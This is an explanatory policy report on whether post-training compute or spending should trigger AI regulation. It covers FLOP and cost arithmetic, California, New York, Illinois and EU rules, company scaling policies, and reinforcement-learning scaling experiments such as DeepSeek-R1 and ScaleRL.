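# Should regulation treat post-training spending as a marker of new capability?

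## What post-training is and how its cost is counted

Post-training is all the training that changes an AI model after its first and usually largest training run. Developers use it to turn a system that continues text into one that answers questions, writes software or carries out tasks on a computer. Several laws and bills tie a developer's duties to the amount of computation used to train a model. Some count post-training toward that amount, or treat a large enough amount of post-training as a sign that the developer has made a new model. How well a rule based on post-training spending works depends on what developers do in post-training, what it costs, and which of those costs the rule counts.

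### From base model to finished system

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what text it produces. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting base model contains much of the information about language, code and the world that the finished system will use, but it may respond to a question with more questions because text on the web often continues that way.

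Fine-tuning continues training the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on its own attempts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe the process. The developer sets a task and a range of permitted actions, such as running code or clicking through a website. The model makes an attempt, a grader, often an automatic test, scores it, and the training algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The simulated software in which this happens is called an RL environment. If every attempt at a task fails, or every attempt succeeds, the algorithm has no difference in scores to learn from, so several interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time.

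Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The stronger model may belong to a competitor. For example, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude models.

Developers mix these methods, and the boundary between pretraining and post-training is not sharp. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes the stages behind Olmo 3, a family of openly documented models. Pretraining is followed by "mid-training", an extension to longer texts, and fine-tuning on worked reasoning. After these shared stages, the pipeline splits to produce one model that follows instructions and another that reasons at length. Each goes through its own further tuning and RL. The newsletter Interconnects, in *Elicitation,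 the simplest way to understand post-training*, counts mid-training as part of post-training. A rule that applies only to post-training would have to say where post-training starts, or leave the choice to the developer.

Developers can also improve a finished model without changing its weights. One way is to add scaffolding, which is the software around the model, such as tools, memory and control loops. Another is to increase inference compute, the computation a model uses when it runs, by letting the model reason for longer or try a problem several times. Neither method is post-training or appears in a count of training compute.

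Researchers disagree about whether post-training gives a model new abilities or mostly draws out those it already has, which affects what "new" means in any rule. Interconnects leans towards the second view, called elicitation, and compares the base model to a Formula 1 chassis, which a team keeps all season while finding most of its speed in changes around it. The newsletter's evidence includes OLMoE, a small open model whose average test score rose from 35 to 48 between two releases with mostly the same pretraining. It also points out that a few thousand RL problems can improve a model's mathematics more than millions of worked examples. But it grants that post-training can teach new skills, and that it is hard to know whether a skill was entirely absent before. The difference may not matter much to the public, since an ability does no harm or good until somebody draws it out. But it matters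 for a spending trigger, because a small sum may be enough to draw out an ability the base model already has.

### The arithmetic

The unit of training computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. The usual estimates go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). To process one token, a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP, roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and costs about twice as much again. For D tokens, then:

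- training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP;
- generating text takes about 2 × N × D FLOP.

The factor of 6 in the formula is a conventional approximation. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) puts the empirical range at 5 to 8. The formula also omits a term that grows with the length of the text. This is safe only when the text is short relative to the width of the model's internal layers, so the formula is less reliable for reasoning models that write very long answers. In models that send each token through only part of the network, N is the number of parameters in use, not the total.

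Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion, or 4.2 × 10²⁰, FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the industry's reference chip, might deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40% of its theoretical peak. At that rate the run takes about 290 chip-hours and, at $2.50 an hour, costs a little over $700. One H100 lacks the memory for such a model, so a team would spread the work over many chips, but the total chip-hours would be roughly the same. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, about 24,000 times the compute of this run.

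The FLOP figure in this example is fairly reliable, but the dollar figure is not. Denain and Wu, who convert FLOP to dollars in the same way, assume that developers get 15 to 35% of peak performance out of their chips in pretraining and fine-tuning, and pay $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Within those ranges, the same run could cost about $500 to $2,400. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used similar formulas to estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, took 2.5 million chip-hours and cost $2.9 million. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours and $5.6 million. The paper's estimate of chip-hours was only about a tenth too low, but its dollar estimate was about half the reported figure because DeepSeek's cost per FLOP was higher than the paper assumed.

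RL needs both formulas because the model first writes its attempts and the algorithm then trains on them. If it trains on every token, the total is 8N FLOP per token. If the developer discards some attempts, generating them still takes 2N FLOP per token. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) reconstructs one step of a published recipe, in which the model makes eight attempts at each of 256 problems, producing 2,048 answers of at most 15,360 tokens each, and the algorithm then updates the weights four times. For the 70-billion-parameter model, one such step would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP if every answer were full length. Twenty-four steps would use as much computation as the whole fine-tuning run above, and RL runs commonly last hundreds of steps. This count is a lower bound because it leaves out the scoring of answers, the traffic between chips and the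 periodic tests of progress. Recipes that run a second model, such as a grader, add that model's computation too.

By the formulas, generating answers should account for only a quarter of the FLOP in RL, but it takes much more chip time than training does. This is because a model writes one token after another, which leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports using about five times as much compute for generating as for training in the RL stage of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and about fourteen times as much for the 7-billion one. The chips assigned to training the larger model spent three-quarters of their time waiting for answers. Denain and Wu accordingly assume that RL gets only 5 to 20% of peak performance (their appendix has 1 to 10%), so a dollar of RL buys at most half as many FLOP as a dollar of fine-tuning. A regulatory trigger based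 on FLOP could therefore rank two projects differently from one based on dollars.

### Three meanings of "post-training spending"

"Post-training spending" can refer to three amounts, which can differ greatly. The narrowest is the computation used in the final run, the training that directly produced the released model. A broader measure adds the computation used for trials, failed attempts and generating data. The broadest is the full bill, which also includes staff, purchased data and training environments.

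DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, built on DeepSeek-V3, is a modest case. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its training used 512 chips for about 80 hours, or 41,000 chip-hours. An experimental predecessor, R1-Zero, had used the same 512 chips for 198 hours, and preparing the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, R1's own run cost about $82,000, and all three items together cost about $295,000. These figures exclude earlier trials on a 30-billion-parameter model, for which the company gives no hours. Whether R1-Zero belongs in R1's total is a matter of definition, but including it more than triples the figure.

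The gap is wider for Olmo 3. The developers ran one fine-tuning stage four times to choose a single setting, using 256 chips for 36 hours each time, and only one of the four runs could be carried into the next stage. Their estimate of $2.75 million for the model, at $2 per chip-hour, implies about 1.4 million chip-hours for pretraining and post-training together. Yet *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that making synthetic data for the fine-tuning and RL stages took about 4.9 million chip-hours on a government supercomputer. Those chips were older and slower, so the hours are not equivalent, but preparing the post-training data may still have used as much computing as training the model.

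Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of research computing costs at OpenAI in 2024 and, among Chinese developers, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. The estimates have wide error bars, and because they cover pretraining as well as post-training, they do not give the ratio for post-training alone. Still, final runs accounted for less than a quarter of the cost at each firm, though their budgets ranged from $141 million to $5 billion.

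Research staff and RL environments add further to the cost. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29 to 49% of the cost of developing the models it examined in depth. RL environments are a newer expense. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of one task at $200 to $2,000, and a faithful replica of a complex workplace product can cost around $300,000. The company Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. At those rates, training on 10,000 tasks costs $24 million for computing and $2 million to $20 million for the tasks. Exclusive use of the same tasks costs four or five times as much, although exclusivity doesn't improve the training.

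Public accounts do not break spending down by model. Anthropic's research and development expense for the first half of 2026 was $9.74 billion, according to R&D World, and its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At least $0.8 billion of the research and development expense must therefore have gone on something other than computing. Neither total shows how much the company spent on post-training, let alone on post-training one model.

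### What a good marker has to do

A regulatory marker is a measurable fact that tells an authority which models deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain that training compute can serve as one because more compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. None of these links is tight. A marker of new capability is at best an indirect marker of new risk, because risk depends on more than what a model can do. It also depends on who wants to misuse the model, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with harm. A model that improves at school mathematics becomes more capable with little change in risk. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests increases risk, even though the model learns nothing new. Some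 risks even fall as models improve, because a more accurate and robust model makes fewer mistakes.

Within those limits, a good marker should catch the changes that matter, including cheap ones, without also catching things like a friendlier tone or a bank's version that knows the bank's own products. Otherwise the authority will receive more reports than it can handle. Developers should know early, if possible before they start training, whether the rule will apply to them. An authority should be able to check the figure cheaply and without access to trade secrets. It should be hard for developers to lower the figure without giving up capability, and the figure should still mean the same thing some years later.

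Heim and Koessler argue that pretraining compute does well on most of these tests. A developer can calculate it from the model's design and the amount of data, a cloud provider can confirm it, and with a given method, less compute produces a weaker model. They add that it rises with the developer's resources, so a rule based on it spares small firms.

The final run of post-training shares some of these advantages, at least for fine-tuning, where the developer fixes the data in advance. RL is harder to forecast because the length of the answers can change during training. A total that includes experiments is complete only at the end of development, and someone has to decide which model each failed trial belongs to. The full bill is the weakest candidate because it changes with salaries and exclusivity deals, and because a fixed sum buys more computation every year. Heim and Koessler cite an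 estimate that the computation available per dollar on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years.

Heim and Koessler would leave post-training out of the count. They argue that re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be a heavy burden, because developers and their customers fine-tune the same base model many times. They also considered the amounts too small to matter, usually about 1% of pretraining compute and at most about 14%, apart from one small robotics model at 200%. The argument about size has weakened since 2024. R1's three items come to about 5% of the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3. In estimating OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI allowed 1 to 30% of base-model compute for its first reasoning models, and the width of that range is a sign of how little outsiders can verify. Finally, Heim and Koessler object that the known scaling laws relate performance to pretraining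 compute alone, so nobody had shown that post-training compute predicts performance in a comparable way. Experiments that vary the amount of RL and hold the base model fixed can test that directly.

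## Where laws and company policies already count post-training

Lawmakers have mostly not followed Heim and Koessler's advice to leave post-training out of the count. Several laws add post-training computation to that of the original training run and compare the total with a fixed threshold, which a developer can reach through pretraining alone. A spending trigger, by contrast, imposes a legal consequence once enough computation or money has gone into post-training itself. California's legislature passed one in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. New York enacted a narrow one in 2025 and replaced it within months. The European Commission applies a version to companies that modify other companies' models.

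### California's vetoed clause

The clearest example is the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047. It passed in August 2024 and would have placed duties on the developers of "covered models". A model could become one in either of two ways:

- a developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, at a cost of more than $100 million;
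- a developer made it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million.

In each case, the cost included only computing, which the developer reasonably assessed at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. It excluded salaries, purchased data and RL environments.

A fine-tuned model had to meet both the FLOP condition and the $10 million condition, so in practice the clause would have covered only projects costing at least five times that amount. At $2.50 per H100-hour and 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, $10 million buys 4 million chip-hours, or about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a fifth of the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP required. Reaching the required FLOP would cost about $52 million, and the dollar condition would start to matter only if a chip-hour cost less than about 48 cents. If RL gets 5 to 20% of a chip's peak performance, as Denain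 and Wu assume, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of it would cost roughly $100 million to $420 million.

Reinforcement learning (RL) might not have counted as fine-tuning under the bill, which never mentioned it. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights "by exposing it to additional data". That plainly covers training on worked examples, but a developer could have disputed whether a model's own attempts in RL were "additional data".

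The $10 million figure had more effect in the bill's definition of a "covered model derivative", a version of a covered model that did not count as a new model and for which the original developer kept some responsibility. A copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP was a derivative if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million did not make a copy either a new covered model or a derivative. But a copy merely combined with other software was a derivative regardless of cost.

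In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) described a clause with the same 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP threshold but no dollar figure. Under that draft, every fine-tune below the threshold was a derivative, however small. By the end of August, the legislature had added a $10 million threshold to both definitions. At 2024 prices, this made almost no difference to which fine-tuned models counted as new, because the FLOP threshold was already stricter. Its main effect was to remove cheap fine-tunes from the class of derivatives. The bill still addressed them indirectly, because the original developer's safety protocol had to explain how its tests dealt with the risks of post-training modifications. That term had no minimum size and covered tool access and the removal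 of safeguards as well as fine-tuning.

From 2027 a state agency could have reset both FLOP figures by regulation, but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that a law based on the cost and size of models could miss smaller, specialised ones that were just as dangerous.

### The European one-third rule

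The European Union uses a proportion, whereas SB 1047 used a fixed amount. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the AI Act's duties for providers, the companies that put general-purpose models on the European market. Someone who modifies another provider's model also becomes a provider if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the indicative sign of such a change is that the modification used more than one-third of the original model's training computation. The guidelines do not bind courts, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will base its enforcement on them and assess each case individually.

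For a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, one-third is 3.3 × 10²⁵, very close to the threshold in SB 1047. For larger models, the European threshold rises, while the Californian one would have stayed the same. If the original model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a modifier could use about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, costing some $290 million at the prices above, before reaching the European threshold. A proportional rule therefore allows the most additional compute, in absolute terms, for changes to the largest models.

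Many developers do not publish their training compute, so a modifier may have no way to work out one-third of it. For that case the guidelines have two fallback figures, which the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists:

- one-third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²², for general-purpose models in general;
- one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, for models with systemic risk.

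At the same prices, these come to about $58,000 and $5.8 million. The fallback can be much stricter than the rule it replaces. If the original developer of a 10²⁶ FLOP model kept that figure secret, a company modifying the model would reach the systemic-risk fallback with a tenth of the computation that the one-third rule would allow.

The European Commission's draft *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to Clarify the Scope* (April 2025) proposed fixed thresholds of roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for the general duties and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the systemic-risk duties. Reaching the lower threshold would cost little more than $5,000. The final text raised the lower threshold about tenfold and made it a fallback. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said that many European businesses modify existing models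 and that small modifications should not burden them unduly.

The Commission's AI Office acknowledged in the draft that it had little evidence for the higher threshold. It assumed that no downstream modification at the time changed systemic risk significantly, and that few or none used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It described the threshold as forward-looking. It argued that the original provider could not reasonably be expected to have allowed for so large a change in its own risk assessment, which is an argument about who should be responsible for the change. The draft contained no measurements of how capability grows with the size of a modification.

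Under the draft guidelines, an original developer that put more than the stated amounts into modifying its own model could also end up with a "distinct model", which needed its own documentation and risk assessment. The final guidelines dropped this. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the two versions and finds that later training by the original developer now always belongs to the same model's lifecycle, which begins with the large pretraining run. A developer can therefore put any amount of RL into its own base model without legally creating a new model, while an outsider doing identical work on the same weights might become a provider. The rationale is that the original developer already has duties throughout the model's life and the outsider may have none. But the one-third rule therefore does not cover the largest post-training projects, which the leading developers carry out themselves.

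Their post-training still counts towards the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Under the Act's recitals, this cumulative total includes compute used for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before release, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Purely diagnostic work, such as running evaluations, does not count. Counting synthetic data generation can raise the total a great deal, as it would for Olmo 3.

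The April draft offered two ways to estimate the figure. A company could multiply the number of chips by the running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved, or it could use the formula 6 × N × D. The draft counted every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, and accepted approximations that changed the result by less than 5%. The formula leaves out the compute used to generate answers, so it would miss at least a quarter of an RL run's total. Counting chips and hours avoids that problem, provided the company measures the share of peak speed achieved during generation as well as training.

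### Cumulative counts in three American states

In September 2025, a year after the veto of SB 1047, Newsom signed California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, or SB 53. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". It sets no separate threshold for fine-tuning. By naming reinforcement learning, SB 53 closed the gap in SB 1047's definition.

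Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for RL. The RL pushes the total over the threshold and turns an unregulated model into a frontier model. If pretraining alone had taken 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the model would already be over the threshold, and no amount of post-training would change its status. A cumulative count can therefore mark when a model first becomes large enough to regulate, but not later changes.

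The law applies a different test to those. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase, but it requires a large developer, one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. One company could use an amount of computation, another a change in test scores, and a third the judgment of a committee.

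New York and Illinois now use the same template. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, counts cumulative compute and leaves "substantially modified" undefined. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, does the same. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, who must assess whether a large developer has complied with the section on frameworks and transparency reports. An outsider will therefore at least see how the developer has applied its own definition of a substantial modification. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), most of the Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, and the duties on frameworks and audits follow a year later.

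None of the three laws clearly settles what happens when one company fine-tunes another's frontier model. The total includes the original run and whatever "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Read literally, this means that even a small fine-tune of a model already over 10²⁶ FLOP produces another model over the threshold. New York's definition of a frontier developer suggests otherwise, since it refers to a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. The Illinois wording is less clear. In May 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) proposed relieving the original developer of responsibility for an unaffiliated company's modified version, and making that company a frontier developer if it met the definition for that version. The amendment did not specify whose computation to count, and the enacted definition omits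 this language.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act included a spending trigger, but only for distillation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing for it cost more than $5 million, regardless of how many FLOP it used. At the prices used above, $5 million corresponds to about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a thirty-fifth of the compute threshold for ordinary training.

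Three features made the clause narrower than it looks. It counted only the cost of the final training run, which left out experiments and probably the cost of generating the stronger model's answers. It defined distillation as producing a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities", so a developer could dispute whether a somewhat weaker copy qualified. Most important, the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million on distilling a rival's model would legally have made a frontier model but would have had none of the duties. The clause would mainly have covered small models that large developers distil from their own big ones.

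Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating amendments; these became law in March 2026, and the amended act takes effect in January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendments replaced the distillation clause and the $100 million cost condition with a test of company revenue. A distilled model now counts only if it passes 10²⁶ FLOP under the ordinary rule. The change brought New York into line with California but left the state without any rule for a cheap model that inherits the abilities of an expensive one.

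The federal government has not set a compute level for frontier models. A presidential executive order has set up a voluntary regime for them, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that the order leaves the compute level to the director of the National Security Agency.

| Rule | What it counts | Who it covers | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
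| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Fine-tuning of a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, costing more than $10 million | The company that does the fine-tuning | A new covered model, with its own safety protocol, shutdown capability and yearly audit |
| EU guidelines (July 2025) | A modification using more than one-third of the original training compute; fallbacks of 3.3 × 10²² and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Downstream modifiers only | The modifier becomes a provider, with duties for its modification |
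| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | Original run, fine-tuning, RL and other material modifications, together more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | A transparency report for each new or substantially modified model; large developers also publish a safety framework and risk assessments |
| RAISE Act, New York, first version (replaced March 2026) | Distillation from a frontier model, with a final run costing more than $5 million | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | A new frontier model, with a safety protocol, test records and a ban on release at unreasonable risk |
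| RAISE Act, amended (from January 2027) | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement to a new state office |
| Illinois law (from January 2027, in part 2028) | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly independent audit |

### Rules that call for new tests

Other rules require the developer to test a model again without changing its legal status. For original developers in Europe, these rules cover much of what the one-third rule does not. According to the April draft, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice would specify when a new version of a model needs a new risk assessment. The Code was published in July 2025. It is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk.

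The Code sets no fixed FLOP threshold for re-testing. Developers that sign it agree to run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which they may define by time, training compute, stage of development, inference compute or the tools a model can use. They must also update their report to the AI Office when they have reasonable grounds to think that their case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include new tools, greater inference compute and further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. It must in any case update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

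The companies' policies once had much more definite triggers. Most used "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for improvements in training methods, so a more efficient method counts as more computation.

| Company | Earlier trigger | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: a fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months. 2024: a fourfold rise, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation | 2026: risk reports every three to six months, and a further discussion when a release is significantly more capable |
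| Google DeepMind | 2024: an aim to test at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress | 2025: a new assessment when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better |
| OpenAI | 2023: a rise of more than twofold in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | 2025: every frontier model for outside release, and updates or distilled models with unexpectedly large gains |

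Anthropic and Google DeepMind each paired a multiple of effective compute with a period of months because the multiple did not capture post-training well. Developers estimate effective compute from trends in how models improve with scale, and those trends come mainly from pretraining. Anthropic explained in its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy that it measured fine-tuning progress in calendar time because it had no more precise way to estimate the effect of fine-tuning. A time-based trigger can catch improvements that cost almost nothing, which a spending trigger would miss, but it doesn't distinguish six months of little post-training from six months of intense RL.

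The public record only partly explains these changes. Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six because the shorter one had led its teams to run frequent evaluations rather than thorough ones. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped the fourfold trigger along with much else. Its main complaint about the old policy was that it was often hard to tell whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, which is a problem with the tests rather than the trigger. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework put more weight on automated evaluations that could keep up with faster improvement. A company that can easily test every significant release has less need for a compute figure to decide when to test.

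The later rules are also harder for outsiders to enforce. Anyone with access to the training logs could have checked, at least roughly, whether effective compute had doubled. But whether an update brought "meaningful new capabilities" depends on which tests the company ran and how hard it tried to bring out the model's best performance.

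## Experiments that vary reinforcement learning compute

A spending trigger assumes that more post-training compute produces more capability. The most direct test is to take one base model, give it more and more reinforcement learning (RL), and measure its performance along the way. Researchers have done this mainly with mathematics, code and games, where a program can check whether the model succeeded. Performance rises with RL compute, and researchers can often predict by how much if they keep to one training method. But the same amount of compute can have very different effects when the method or the base model changes.

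### How a model learns from checkable answers

R1-Zero, the experimental predecessor of DeepSeek's R1, shows the process in a simple form, because DeepSeek applied RL directly to the base model of DeepSeek-V3 without any fine-tuning first. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the procedure:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each question, reasoning at length before it gives a result. Each training step uses 32 questions, so it draws on 512 answers.
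2. A program scores every answer. In mathematics it compares the result with the known solution, and in programming it runs tests on the code. Answers in the required format earn an additional reward.
3. The algorithm compares each answer with the other 15 for the same question. It subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the answer's advantage.
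4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each change and penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is right, its advantage is about +3.9, and the algorithm reinforces it strongly. If none is right, every advantage is zero, so this kind of RL needs a model that already succeeds occasionally.

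### What DeepSeek's spending bought

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. The model's first-attempt score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its accuracy on the hardest problems in the MATH problem set rose from about 55% to 90%. Some of the improvement came suddenly at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens.

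The R1-Zero run accounted for about $202,000 of DeepSeek's disclosed spending on R1-Zero and R1. According to CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, the company first published a cost estimate in a peer-reviewed *Nature* article, months after releasing R1. The run multiplied the AIME score by five using 101,000 chip-hours, which is 3.6% of the total DeepSeek reported for V3 and far below Europe's one-third threshold.

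R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME, at 79.8%, and its own run took 41,000 chip-hours, less than half as many as R1-Zero's. DeepSeek started from the same base model but mixed RL with fine-tuning on worked examples, in a pipeline designed to pass on R1-Zero's reasoning ability. A comparison of the final runs alone would make the smaller one look more effective, although it benefited from the work on the larger one.

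The last stage of R1's training was another 1,700 steps of RL, partly aimed at producing answers people would like. During this stage, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers its answers, rose from 62.1 to 87.6. Its AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. This stage would be included in a count of RL compute like any other, although most of the improvement was closer to a better style than to a new ability.

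Gains were also uneven across subjects. V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base, scored 39.2% on AIME, about half of R1's score. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, V3 scored 42.0% and R1 49.2%. DeepSeek says it had applied little RL to software tasks because checking the work takes a long time. One can infer little about which abilities improved from the size of an RL budget without also knowing what the developer trained on.

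### A curve for RL compute

A single run cannot establish how reliably compute predicts performance. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied this systematically in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* called it the first definitive paper on the subject.

Most of the experiments used one model with 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers set aside 1,000 problems for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times, and the researchers recorded the share of attempts that succeeded. They compared individual design choices in runs of about 4,000 chip-hours, then tested combinations in runs of 16,000. Finally, they trained the model for 100,000 chip-hours with the best combination, which they named ScaleRL.

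They fitted the results of each run to an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

- R is the share of test attempts that succeed after C chip-hours of RL.
- R₀ is the share that succeed before RL begins.
- A is the ceiling, the share that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit.
- Cmid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, A − R₀.
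- B determines how steeply the curve rises. A larger B means that the model gets through the middle of the curve with a smaller increase in compute.

An S-shaped curve suits the data because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. It rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off.

The researchers tested whether the early part of a run could predict the rest. For the largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours and extended it to 100,000, and the model's later results followed it closely. Three separate runs of the same recipe had ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so the result did not depend much on luck.

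The same equation shows why compute is a poor way to compare different recipes. Suppose two recipes start at R₀ = 0.3, with Cmid = 10,000 chip-hours and B = 1, but one has a ceiling of 0.6 and the other 0.7.

| Chip-hours of RL | Success rate with ceiling 0.6 | Success rate with ceiling 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 20,000 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 40,000 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 80,000 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

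With either recipe in the table, more compute always produces a better model, but a model trained with more compute on one recipe may be worse than a model trained with less on the other. The better recipe reaches 0.57 after 20,000 chip-hours, while the other is still at 0.54 after 40,000 and needs 80,000 to reach 0.57. The better recipe reaches 0.6 after 30,000 chip-hours, a level the other never reaches, however much compute it uses. A regulatory threshold of 35,000 chip-hours would therefore cover the weaker model trained for 40,000 and miss the stronger one trained for 30,000.

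The gap between these invented ceilings is close to one that Khatri and colleagues measured. In their setup, one program generates the model's answers and another trains the model on them, and the two can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using higher numerical precision in the model's final layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, FLOP counts did not depend on precision, so this change would not increase the count.

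Other changes mainly affected speed. For example, when the chips that generate answers kept working while others updated the weights, the ceiling stayed about the same, but the chips spent less time idle, so the model approached the ceiling sooner. Such a run uses fewer chip-hours and costs less, but each token still requires as many FLOP.

The differences between recipes shrank once the researchers combined the best choices. When they reversed one element of ScaleRL at a time, most versions approached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. Two laboratories that both use a good modern recipe may therefore get more similar results from a given budget than the table suggests. But a legal threshold also has to work for laboratories with worse recipes and for better future recipes.

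Short runs can also be misleading about a training recipe. Training on larger batches of problems, or allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, slowed the model's early progress but raised its performance ceiling. An authority that compared two such models early in training might misjudge which would end up more capable. The choice of base model also mattered, as the larger Llama 4 Scout outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the RL compute.

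The paper's predictions apply most directly to new problems of the same kind as the training problems. The 8-billion-parameter model's AIME results also improved steadily, and a joint run on mathematics and code produced a smooth curve for each. But some small-batch runs kept improving on the 1,000 test problems after their progress on outside benchmarks had stalled. So even within one recipe, a developer can predict success at the practised task more confidently than success at the tasks that would concern a regulator.

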